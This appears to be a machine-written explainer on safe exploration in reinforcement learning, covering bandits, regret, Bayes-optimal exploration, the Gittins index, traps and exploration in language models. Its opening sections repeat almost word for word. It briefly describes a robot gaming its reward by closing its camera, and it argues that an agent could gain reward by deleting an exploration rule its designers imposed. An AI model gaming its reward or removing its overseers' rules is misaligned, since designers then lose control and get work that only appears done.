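# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning, and whether exploratory actions maximise reward

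## Reinforcement learning and the need to explore

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns how to act by trial and error. Everything the agent acts on is its *environment*. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and over time it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right, so it has to try things out, including some actions that look worse in advance than what it already knows how to do. Trying such actions is *exploration*. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent explore without unacceptable harm.

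### States, actions and rewards

At every step the environment is in some *state*. The agent picks an *action*, receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of picking each action in each state. For a cleaning robot, the state might be the positions of the robot and the dirt, an action might be a turn of the wheels, and the reward might be one point for each patch it cleans.

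The usual formal model is the *Markov decision process*, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define by five ingredients:

- S, the set of states
- A, the set of actions
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1

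"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. This is less restrictive than it sounds because, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, one can always define the state to include the whole past.

The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

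With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. One can also read discounting as making the agent behave as if the task had a 1 − γ chance of ending at the next step. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which rewards count. Murphy notes that when the horizon is fixed and known, designers can set γ to 1 and simply add up the rewards.

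The smallest interesting case is the *multi-armed bandit*, which has only one state and is named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each machine, or "arm", pays out at its own unknown rate, and pulling one arm does not affect the others.

The agent usually starts without knowing P or r. It can represent what it knows by assigning a probability to each way the world might be. These initial probabilities are its *prior* beliefs, which it updates to *posterior* beliefs using Bayes' rule after each observation. Suppose a slot machine pays out either 70% or 20% of the time, and the agent initially assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. After a single payout, its posterior probability for the 70% rate is (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.78.

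Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, model ignorance in this way, with one belief covering both the dynamics and the rewards. They also let the agent's beliefs about different actions be correlated, so that evidence about one action bears on another. This is important for safety because it lets an agent learn about an action before taking it. For example, a robot that slips on a gentle slope learns something about steep ones. The drawback is computational. Murphy calls the exact belief and its optimal policy "wildly intractable" for environments whose state the agent cannot fully observe, and practical systems use approximations.

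Researchers mostly judge a learning agent by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the *informed-optimal* policy, which is the best policy for an agent that already knows the true environment and its rewards. In a bandit, expected regret is the sum, over all inferior arms, of the gap between the arm's average reward and the best arm's, multiplied by the expected number of pulls. An arm that is worse by 0.3 and gets 20 pulls adds 6 to the regret. How regret grows with time matters most. If it grows linearly, the agent keeps losing about the same amount per round, but if it grows sublinearly, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

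Regret measures only lost reward. If a robot breaks a vase and the reward function does not penalise this, its regret is unchanged.

### How a greedy agent gets stuck

The *greedy action* is the one with the highest expected immediate reward on present beliefs, ignoring anything the agent would learn. An *exploratory action* is one that the agent takes wholly or partly for what it may reveal, or that deliberate randomness produces, when another action has the higher expected immediate reward. (An agent can also count the later use of what it will learn as part of an action's worth, and the best policy by that standard is *Bayes-optimal*.)

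An agent that always takes the action with the highest average reward so far can get stuck on a worse one. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) repeats a classic example of this. As an illustration, suppose one machine pays 1 on 70% of pulls, another pays 1 on 40%, and the agent tries each once before acting greedily. With probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, the better machine pays nothing and the worse one pays out. The better machine's average is then 0. The worse machine's average may drop later, but after one success it can never reach 0, so the agent never returns to the better machine and never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. Over a thousand rounds, the possibility of this start adds about 36 to the agent's expected regret.

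Slivkins and colleagues work out exactly when this happens for any finite set of candidate reward functions. It depends on whether the set contains a *decoy*, a false reward function that is correct about the payout of the arm it ranks best, even though another arm is actually better. An agent that believes the decoy pulls that arm, sees the payouts it expected, and keeps pulling it. If the set contains a decoy, then after one trial of each arm the greedy agent has a positive, though possibly very small, chance of staying on the decoy's arm forever, so its expected regret grows linearly. If there is no decoy, the greedy approach works. For example, an agent that knows two machines' payout rates add up to 1 can learn that one rate is 0.4 and infer that the other is 0.6. But any reasonable algorithm does well on problems without decoys, so they are weak evidence for the greedy approach, and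 the paper shows that it fails on almost all instances of several standard families of bandit problem. Results are more mixed for *contextual* bandits, where the agent sees some information about the situation before each choice, because enough variety in the situations can make deliberate exploration unnecessary.

Many real problems, however, end after a limited time, as clinical trials and product launches do. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) splits the regret over a fixed number of rounds T into two parts. The first comes from settling on a wrong arm, and equals T times the sum, over the worse arms, of each arm's gap multiplied by the probability of settling on that arm. The second is the one-off regret from trying arms before giving up on them. Exploration reduces the first part but raises the second, so it can increase total regret when T is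 small.

Their remedy keeps the greedy rule but adds a few imaginary pulls to each arm's record. The agent ranks arms by (successes + α) / (pulls + β). With α = β = 2, the better machine in the example above scores 2/3 after its failure, and the worse machine scores 1 after its success. As the agent keeps pulling the worse machine, that machine's score moves towards 0.4. Once the score drops below 2/3, the agent tries the better machine again. Adding more imaginary pulls makes a permanent mistake exponentially less likely but leads to more real pulls on bad arms. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, well-tuned versions matched or beat leading exploration algorithms.

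The result shows that the right amount of exploration depends on how many rounds are left to use the findings. I don't think it shows that a purely greedy rule is enough, because the padded rule still explores. It begins by pulling every arm and later returns to arms that have given poor rewards.

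## Reinforcement learning and the need to explore

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns how to act by trial and error. The program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and over time it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been right, so it has to try different actions, some of which will look worse in advance than those it already knows. Trying such actions is *exploration*. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent explore without unacceptable harm.

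### States, actions and rewards

At every step the environment is in some *state*. The agent picks an *action* and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* gives the probability that it picks each action in each state. For a cleaning robot, the state might be the positions of the robot and the dirt, an action might be a turn of the wheels, and the reward might be one point for each patch it cleans.

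The usual formal model is the *Markov decision process*, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define by five ingredients:

- S, the set of states
- A, the set of actions
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1

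"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. This assumption can always be met by defining the state to include the whole past, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*.

The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to reach the reward sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. One can also read the discount as a probability, with the agent behaving as if there were a 1 − γ chance that everything stops at the next step. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which rewards count. Murphy notes that when the horizon is fixed and known, designers can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards.

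The smallest interesting case, the *multi-armed bandit*, has only one state. The name comes from the image of a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each machine, or "arm", pays out at its own unknown rate, and pulling one arm doesn't affect the others.

The agent usually starts without knowing P or r. It can represent what it does know as a probability for each way the world might be. The probabilities it starts with are its *prior* beliefs, and Bayes' rule turns them into *posterior* beliefs after each observation. Suppose a slot machine pays out either 70% or 20% of the time, and the agent starts by giving each possibility a probability of one half. After a single payout, its posterior probability for the 70% rate is (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.78.

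In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) model ignorance this way, with one belief that covers both the dynamics and the rewards. They also let the agent's beliefs about different states and actions depend on one another, so that evidence about one informs beliefs about others. This matters for safety because the agent can learn about an action before taking it. For example, a robot that slips on a gentle slope learns something about steep ones. The drawback is that the computation is difficult. When part of the world is hidden from the agent, Murphy calls the exact belief and its corresponding policy "wildly intractable", and practical systems use approximations.

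Researchers mostly judge a learning agent by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the *informed-optimal* policy, which is the best policy for an agent that already knows the true environment and its rewards. In a bandit, each inferior arm contributes the gap between its average payout and the best arm's, multiplied by its expected number of pulls, and the regret is the total of these contributions. An arm that is worse by 0.3 and gets 20 pulls adds 6 to the regret. How regret grows with time matters most. If it grows linearly, the agent keeps losing about the same amount per round. If it grows more slowly (sublinearly), the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

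Regret measures only what the reward function measures. If the reward function leaves out vases, breaking one doesn't change a robot's regret.

### How a greedy agent gets stuck

The *greedy action* is the one with the highest expected immediate reward on present beliefs, ignoring anything the agent would learn. An *exploratory action* is one that the agent takes wholly or partly for what it may reveal, or that deliberate randomness produces, when another action has the higher expected immediate reward. (An agent can also count the later use of what it will learn, and the policy with the best expected total by that standard is *Bayes-optimal*.)

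An agent that always takes the greedy action can get stuck on a worse option, as in a classic example repeated in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025). In a version with illustrative numbers, one machine pays 1 on 70% of pulls, another pays 1 on 40%, and the agent tries each once. With probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, the better machine pays nothing and the worse one pays out. The better machine's average is then 0. The worse machine's average may drop later, but after one success it can never reach 0, so a greedy agent never pulls the better machine again and never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. Over a thousand rounds, the possibility of this unlucky start adds about 36 to the agent's expected regret.

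Slivkins and colleagues determine exactly when this happens for any finite set of candidate reward functions. They define a *decoy* as a false reward function that ranks a suboptimal arm highest but predicts that arm's reward correctly. An agent that believes the decoy keeps pulling that arm because the rewards match its expectations. If the candidate set contains a decoy, a greedy agent that has tried each arm once has some positive (possibly very small) chance of staying on the decoy's arm forever, so its expected regret grows linearly.

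A greedy agent succeeds when the problem has no decoy. For example, if it knows that two machines' payout rates add up to 1, it can infer from a rate of 0.4 on one machine that the other's rate is 0.6, without trying it. But such problems are easy for any reasonable algorithm, so success on them is weak evidence in favour of greedy agents, which fail on almost all instances of several standard families of bandit problem.

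Many real problems, however, last only a limited time, as clinical trials and product launches do. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, split the regret over a fixed number of rounds into the loss from settling on a wrong arm, which grows with every round, and a one-off loss from trying arms before giving up on them. Exploration reduces the first loss but increases the second, and over a short horizon the increase can outweigh the reduction.

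Their remedy keeps the greedy rule but adds a few imaginary pulls to each machine's record, so the agent ranks machines by (successes + α) / (pulls + β). With α = β = 2, the unlucky better machine in the example above scores 2/3 after its failure, and the worse machine scores 1 after its success. As the agent keeps pulling the worse machine, that machine's score heads towards 0.4. Once it drops below 2/3, the agent tries the better machine again. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, well-tuned versions of this rule matched or beat leading exploration algorithms.

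The padded rule starts by pulling every arm and later returns to arms that have given low rewards, so this hardly vindicates pure greed. This sort of optimism also leaves some risk. Poole and Mackworth warn in their textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* that, without another way to explore, a good action can still get a low estimate by chance and never recover from it. The right amount of exploration depends on how many rounds remain in which to use the findings.

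### Two kinds of ignorance

So far, the agent has not known where an action leads or what reward it brings. It may also be wrong or unsure about what its designers want. The reward function that it treats as their wish is its *assumed objective*, which may differ from what they actually want.

Exploration can teach an agent how its environment works, but it need not teach the agent what its designers want. Suppose the household robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) is rewarded according to how little dirt its camera sees. It can earn the full reward by closing its eyes. More exploration would only make it more likely to discover this trick, and every trial would confirm that the trick earns reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) tested two standard algorithms in a set of small environments. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but both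 failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted. Leike and colleagues had expected this, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for noticing the difference.

The same robot can do harm even with a good objective. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes it trying quicker ways to mop and pushing the mop into an electrical outlet. Its designers want fast mopping and no electrical fires, and its reward may reflect both. But the robot doesn't yet know that outlets are dangerous, and it learns this only by putting a mop into one.

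### Episodes, resets and simulators

Much of reinforcement learning takes place in *episodes*. An episode runs until the agent reaches a terminal state, such as the end of a game. The environment then *resets* to a starting state, which undoes any damage the agent caused, and the agent keeps only what it has learned. In *continual* tasks, the interaction goes on without resets, so the agent has to deal with the results of everything it has done.

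Resets make heavy exploration practical, and agents can need a lot of it. In a bandit problem, an agent learns something about an arm from a single pull. But in reinforcement learning with many states, each decision is a whole multi-stage plan, and purely random exploration can incur regret that grows exponentially with the horizon, as Foster and Rakhlin (2023) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. For example, if a door opens only after ten correct left-or-right choices in a row, an agent that chooses at random gets through once in 1,024 attempts on average.

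In a simulator those attempts only use electricity, and in a video game the worst outcome is a lost score. A physical robot, however, either cannot be reset or needs a person to repair it. Moldovan and Abbeel note that most exploration algorithms with good guarantees rely on *ergodicity*, the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Their counterexample is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. A state from which the agent can never again reach good reward is called a *trap*, and a single exploratory action may be enough to put the agent in one.

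Amodei and colleagues recommend doing as much exploration as possible in simulation, but they doubt that this can be enough, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. An agent might learn to recognise danger in simulation and then explore more cautiously in the real world, but it will still have to do some of its learning there.

Exploration puts someone at a disadvantage even when nothing crashes. Slivkins and colleagues observe that when a system explores by trying actions on its users, the present user takes the risk while later users get most of the benefit.

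### A ten-round example

A very small problem is enough to test most of the arguments about exploration. An agent chooses between two actions in each of ten rounds.

| Action | Payoff | What the agent knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| K (known) | 0.5 every round | everything |
| U (unknown) | either 1 every round or 0 every round | probability 0.3 that it is 1 |

The only randomness is in which kind of U the agent faces. U does not vary from round to round, so one trial reveals which kind it is. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is the sum of the ten rewards. The agent can switch between K and U at any time, and trying U does no damage.

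### How safe exploration became a named problem

Work on safe exploration goes back at least to 2008, and the early work was mostly about robots. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel objected that some earlier methods judged safety by the agent's best estimate of the world and ignored how uncertain that estimate was. They proposed counting a way of exploring as safe only if the agent could still return to its starting state with a probability that the user sets in advance. They modelled this on a novice pilot of a toy helicopter, who lifts it slightly off the ground, puts it straight back down, and at first never flies higher than it could safely drop. The same year, García and Fernández's *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* started from a poor but robust controller and improved it carefully, on tasks ranging from parking a car to hovering a helicopter.

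*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), also by García and Fernández, organised the field by dividing its methods into those that change what the agent optimises, for instance by penalising risk, and those that change how it explores, for instance with advice from a teacher. They complained that most exploration methods ignored the risk of actions.

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* introduced safe exploration to readers concerned about AI in general. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that engineers could often hard-code a response to danger. For example, a helicopter that comes too close to the ground can be programmed to climb, whatever its policy recommends. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. They thought it unlikely to work for an agent that runs a power grid. They also suspected that more sophisticated exploration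 might be more dangerous than random actions, because an agent that follows a bad plan consistently can carry it much further.

Whether an exploratory action maximises reward is a separate question from whether it is safe. An action may be the best bet for reward and still endanger bystanders, or it may be harmless and serve no purpose. Three questions therefore need separate answers. Can an exploratory action truthfully be said to maximise reward under some *conjectured objective*, meaning a reward function and beliefs about the world that would make the action optimal, whether or not the agent believes them to be true? When is it acceptable to take an action that looks worse than the best known option? And how can an agent find out that its assumed objective is wrong while keeping its exploration within limits?

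## Exploring because information is worth its cost

Given what an agent knows, giving up reward now to try an action can be the right choice, even if the trial doesn't lead to more reward later. In the ten-round example, we can calculate exactly when this is true.

### Three standards for judging an action

Under the greedy standard, K is better because its certain reward of 0.5 is higher than U's average reward of 0.3. Under the informed-optimal standard, the better choice depends on which kind of U the agent faces. Applying the Bayes-optimal standard requires comparing whole plans, including what the agent will do after a trial.

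Always taking K gives 5. Trying U first and then keeping to the better action gives an expected return of

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (9 × 0.5) = 6.15

Putting off the trial only wastes time, since each round of delay lowers this figure by 0.15. The Bayes-optimal plan therefore starts with U.

| First action | Greedy | Bayes-optimal | Informed-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | yes | no | only if U pays 0 |
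| U | no | yes | only if U pays 1 |

Suppose the agent tries U and gets nothing, which happens 70% of the time. Trying U was worse than choosing K by both the greedy and the informed-optimal standards, but it was still the best action given what the agent believed at the time.

An informed agent would earn 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 on average. The Bayes-optimal plan therefore has an expected regret of 0.35, compared with 1.5 for always taking K. No policy can avoid the 0.35, because an agent that doesn't know which U it faces has to give up some reward to find out. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that a Bayes-optimal policy usually earns less than the informed-optimal one because it may use some actions to learn.

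### What a trial is worth

The *value of information* is the gain in expected future reward from deciding after an observation rather than before it. With nine rounds left after the first, an agent that hasn't seen U's payoff would do best to choose K every time, earning 4.5. An agent that has seen it expects 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 5.85, so the information is worth 1.35. Trying U in the first round gives up 0.2 in expected reward, because U's expected payoff is 0.3 and K's is 0.5. The net gain is 1.15, the difference between the expected ten-round totals of 6.15 with the trial and 5 without it.

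With n rounds left, the information adds 0.15 × (n − 1) to the expected reward, while the trial itself always gives up 0.2. The trial therefore raises the expected total only if at least three rounds remain. With three rounds left, the expected total is 1.6 with the trial and 1.5 for always taking K; with two left, the totals are 0.95 and 1.

Whether the trial is worthwhile also depends on how likely the agent thinks U is to give a reward of 1. If that probability is p, the trial is worthwhile when p is greater than 1/(n + 1). A 10% chance is enough with ten rounds left, and a 1% chance is enough with a hundred.

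Information has value only if it might change what the agent does. If U's reward were either 0.4 or 0, no result could make the agent switch from K, so trying U would be worthless however uncertain the agent was. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a 1999 method by Dearden and others that uses this idea, scoring each action by its expected value plus the expected gain from learning its true value. That gain is positive only if the agent might discover that its favourite action is worse than the runner-up, or that another action is better than the favourite. The method looks just one step ahead, so it can undervalue an observation that is useful only in combination with later ones.

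### Making the belief part of the state

The same calculation works for any Markov decision process if the agent's belief becomes part of the state. An agent that has seen U fail is in a different situation from one that hasn't tried it, even though nothing in the environment has changed. In a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, each state is a pair (s, b) of the ordinary state s and the belief b. After each action the environment moves to s′, and Bayes' rule turns b into b′. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace the idea to work on "dual control" in engineering, which began around 1961.

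The best achievable value satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. For an agent that knows the rewards but not the dynamics, Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* gives it as

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, b, a) is the probability of reaching s′, averaged over all the environments the agent considers possible. If the agent doesn't know the rewards either, R becomes the expected reward under b, and the sum also runs over the rewards the agent might see.

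With a finite number of states, the belief can be a table of counts. If a robot's counts for a wet floor, including its prior, are three safe crossings and one slip, it estimates a 3/4 chance of crossing safely next time. After another slip, the estimate drops to 3/5. When the robot plans ahead, it takes into account that each new outcome will change its estimate.

In the ten-round example, the ordinary state never changes, so the value depends only on the number of rounds left, n, and the probability p:

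V(n, p) = max { 0.5 + V(n − 1, p),  p × n + (1 − p) × 0.5 × (n − 1) }

The left-hand option is to take K and stay uncertain, and the right-hand option is to try U and then use the better action. With p = 0.3, working backwards from the last round gives values of 0.5, 1 and 1.6 for one, two and three rounds, and 6.15 for ten. The equation contains no bonus for exploring. When trying U has the higher value, it is because it leads to beliefs from which the agent can earn more.

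### The Gittins index

With many unknown arms, the agent has to keep track of its beliefs about all of them at once, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of arms. In 1979 Gittins proved that for one class of problems the agent can rate each arm separately and pull the one with the highest rating. The rating, now called the *Gittins index*, is

G = max over τ of E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] / E[ Σ γᵗ ]

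Both sums run from the first pull until the agent stops at time τ, which can depend on what the agent has seen. The index is thus the highest average reward per round, with later rounds discounted, that the agent can get from the arm by choosing when to stop.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain it as the sure payoff that would be just as good as the uncertain option. Suppose the choice between K and U goes on forever with a discount factor γ. The best way to use U is to pull it once, continue if it pays 1 and quit if it pays 0. Its index is then

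G = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9, the index is about 0.81, so the agent should try U even if K gives a reward of 0.8. With γ = 0.5, the index is about 0.46, so the agent should take the sure reward of 0.5. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the general rule that an agent should experiment when the index is above the sure reward and avoid the uncertain option when it is below.

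Simpler ratings can fail, as Scully and Terenin show with closed boxes. The agent may open as many boxes as it likes, at a cost of 1 each, but it can keep the contents of only one. It has already opened a box containing 10, and two boxes are still closed:

| Closed box | Contents | Expected contents minus cost | Gain from opening it and stopping | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
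| B | 18 with probability 1/5, otherwise 0 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 13 |

If the agent went by expected contents minus the cost of opening, it would stop, since 6 and 2.6 are both less than 10. This would be a mistake, because the 10 stays available whatever the agent finds. Looking one step ahead avoids this mistake but leads the agent to open box A first. Opening A and then, if it is empty, B gives 11.3 on average, while starting with B gives 11.4, the best possible average. The index correctly puts B first. B's index is the value of G at which the expected improvement, 1/5 × (18 − G), equals the cost of 1. The loss from looking only one step ahead is small here, but Scully and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

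The theorem requires that the agent pull one arm at a time and that an arm's state change only when the agent pulls it. The arms must also be independent, so that pulling one reveals nothing about another. The standard result assumes an endless series of rounds with a constant discount factor. A robot that learns about steep slopes from gentle ones breaks the independence condition, and one that drives into another room also violates the theorem's conditions because it changes which actions it can take next. Even if the only change is that the agent may keep a box without opening it, the index no longer solves the problem exactly, although Scully and Terenin report that rules based on the index often still perform well.

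### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Outside such special cases, computing the Bayes-optimal policy is rarely practical. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that if every state can lead to every other, a problem with |S| states has |S|ᵗ reachable combinations of state and belief after t steps, so ten states give ten billion combinations after ten steps.

*Bayes-CPACE* (2018) cites two older results showing that planning over beliefs is inherently hard in general. With a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for solving them. With an infinite horizon, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

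Researchers therefore approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. For example, *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduces a method that draws possible environments from the agent's belief and searches ahead in each of them. The method provably converges to the Bayes-optimal policy, but only with infinitely many samples.

### Whether a Bayesian agent needs a separate exploration step

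Many algorithms add an *exploration step*, a rule that sometimes overrides the action with the highest estimated value. Arguably, an ideal Bayesian agent doesn't need one. Exploring makes sense when an action probably won't cause irreversible harm and what it reveals will bring in more reward before the horizon than the agent loses by trying it. A Bayes-optimal agent already includes both considerations in its calculation, so it explores when doing so is worthwhile, without a separate rule.

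An extra step can therefore only lower the agent's own estimate of its expected reward. Suppose a rule makes the agent in the ten-round example take the wrong action 10% of the time after it has learned U's reward. Over nine rounds, the rule reduces its total reward by 0.45 on average and gives it no new information. An agent that could change its own program would expect more reward if it deleted this rule.

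Traps make the case stronger. If a forced step has a 0.1% chance per round of putting the agent in a trap, the agent has about a 63% chance of being trapped within a thousand rounds, and that chance approaches 100% if the rule never stops. A Bayes-optimal agent can also end up in a trap, but it takes the risk only when its beliefs make it worthwhile.

The main objection is that the agent may have bad beliefs and never discover it. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives some probability to every computable environment and maximises expected discounted reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a *dogmatic prior* that keeps AIXI following almost any policy, however poor.

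The construction starts from an arbitrary computable policy π and an imaginary world that behaves normally while the agent follows π. If the agent departs from π, the reward in this world is 0 forever after. The prior gives this world a relative weight of 1/(1 + ε) and gives the ordinary mixture of worlds the remaining ε/(1 + ε). As long as the agent follows π, this world and the mixture predict the same observations, so the evidence never changes their weights.

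With ε = 0.05, the agent is about 95% sure that departing from π would be punished forever. If the best possible value is 1, it expects departing to be worth at most 0.048. It therefore keeps following π as long as it expects π to be worth more than 0.05, even if another policy would earn 1. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to sets of environments that do not contain the Bayesian mixture.

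A longer horizon doesn't give such an agent more reason to explore. If the ten-round example were extended far enough, any positive probability of success would justify trying U, because a failed trial loses only one round's reward. But an agent might be 97% sure that touching U would end all reward, and otherwise expect it to give a reward of 1 every round. Touching U then has an expected reward of 0.03 per round, compared with 0.5 for K, whether ten rounds remain or a million.

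Leike and Hutter say that adding an exploration component can alleviate the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats this diagnosis and suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a randomly drawn guess about the world. But this brings back the kind of deviation that the argument was meant to remove, and the deviation is fatal if the danger the agent expects is real.

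Defenders of the pure Bayesian agent can reply that the problem is its prior. A world with a special law that punishes one particular action takes longer to describe than a world without it, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives the first world little weight. Evidence of real dangers also tends to be available without taking the dangerous action. For example, people can learn what a large nuclear war would do from smaller tests and models.

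This reply works for many far-fetched fears, but it doesn't remove the objection. A description's length depends on the language it is written in, and Leike and Hutter get their dogmatic prior from an unlucky choice of language. Some traps may also leave no evidence until the agent falls into them. Another proposal is to let the agent defer to a human when it suspects a trap.

The argument shows that an agent cannot expect, given its own beliefs, to gain from overriding its Bayes-optimal plan. It doesn't show that those beliefs are accurate, so designers who doubt the agent's prior may have good reason to add exploration that is wasteful by the agent's own estimates. An agent that can't compute the Bayes-optimal plan may also do better with a crude exploration rule than without one.

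### Teaching language models to use what they learn

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, applied the Bayes-adaptive idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. As these models write out their reasoning, they sometimes try an approach, decide it was wrong and go back. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning gives the models no firm reason to do this, because exploration happens during training and a policy that has memorised the right answers can be optimal on the training problems.

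The theoretical example is a branching tree with four equally likely answers. A fixed policy picks one answer and is right a quarter of the time. An adaptive policy gets feedback on each attempt, so it can rule out answers until it finds the right one. The gap between the two policies grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. However, the adaptive policy gets feedback and further attempts, and a model answering a real question often has neither.

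The training method, BARL, samples five chains of reasoning for each problem and treats their answers and the correct answer as competing hypotheses. It then values each reasoning step by averaging over these hypotheses. A hypothesis gets more weight if the model assigns its answer a high probability, and less if the rewards so far differ from those expected under the hypothesis. The method therefore encourages the model to change its approach when the rewards are evidence against the answer it gave the highest probability.

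In a small test, a model had to produce the symbol in its prompt three times in a row within 29 steps. The researchers trained it on the symbols 0 and 1, then tested it on 2. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning memorised the training solutions and failed on 2, while the model trained with BARL learned to try other triplets and generalised.

The improvement on mathematics was smaller. Zhang and colleagues trained three models with three random seeds each and tested them on four benchmarks. They compared BARL with GRPO, a common method that here rewarded correct final answers, and with a version of GRPO that also rewarded progress towards the answer.

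| Model | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9% | 58.7% | 59.3% |

BARL also uses the progress reward, so the difference between the last two columns is the best estimate of what the Bayesian weighting adds, an average of 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy for each method, which may make all the figures slightly too high. The reductions in length were larger. In an analysis mainly of the smallest model, BARL needed up to 39% fewer tokens (pieces of text) than the progress version and up to 50% fewer than GRPO.

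Reconsidering more often did not in itself improve accuracy. The untrained base model showed more signs of reconsidering than the BARL model but was less accurate. This fits the theory, in which a trial is worth making only if its result could improve a later choice.

### Exploration without an exploration bonus

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether exploration can emerge from training on reward alone. They call their objective greedy, but in their main experiments it also counts reward from later episodes. They fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to choose among three slot machines whose payout rates stayed the same for a random number of episodes.

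Information is useful only if the agent can remember it and the situation comes up again. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect knowledge, the model scored 0.70 when the rates lasted 30 episodes on average, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. Its score fell to 0.04 when the rates lasted only one episode on average, and to −0.05 when they lasted 30 episodes but its memory was limited to 32 tokens.

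The theory fits less well with the finding that the model still explored the slot machines, with little loss of performance, when the researchers stopped crediting its actions with reward from later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to an effect like Thompson sampling, in which varied memories lead to varied choices. The model had also learned from exploration that its designers supplied, because its training data came from agents that chose actions uniformly at random. The reward may still have taught it when to explore.

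*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective instead. Its method, ReMax, scores a policy by the best reward it would get in M attempts, averaged over the agent's uncertainty. In one example, exactly one of two arms pays 1, and the agent gives one arm a 75% chance of being the one that pays. With a single attempt, it should always choose that arm. With two attempts, the best policy chooses it 75% of the time, because repeating the same arm can't improve the result.

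The same calculation for K and U, with M = 2, gives a policy that picks U 30% of the time. Unlike the total reward in the ten-round example, this objective counts only the better of the two attempts, so a failed trial of U doesn't lower the score if the other attempt is K. Both attempts come from the same fixed policy, which is why it picks between K and U at random. An agent that could plan its two attempts together would try each action once.

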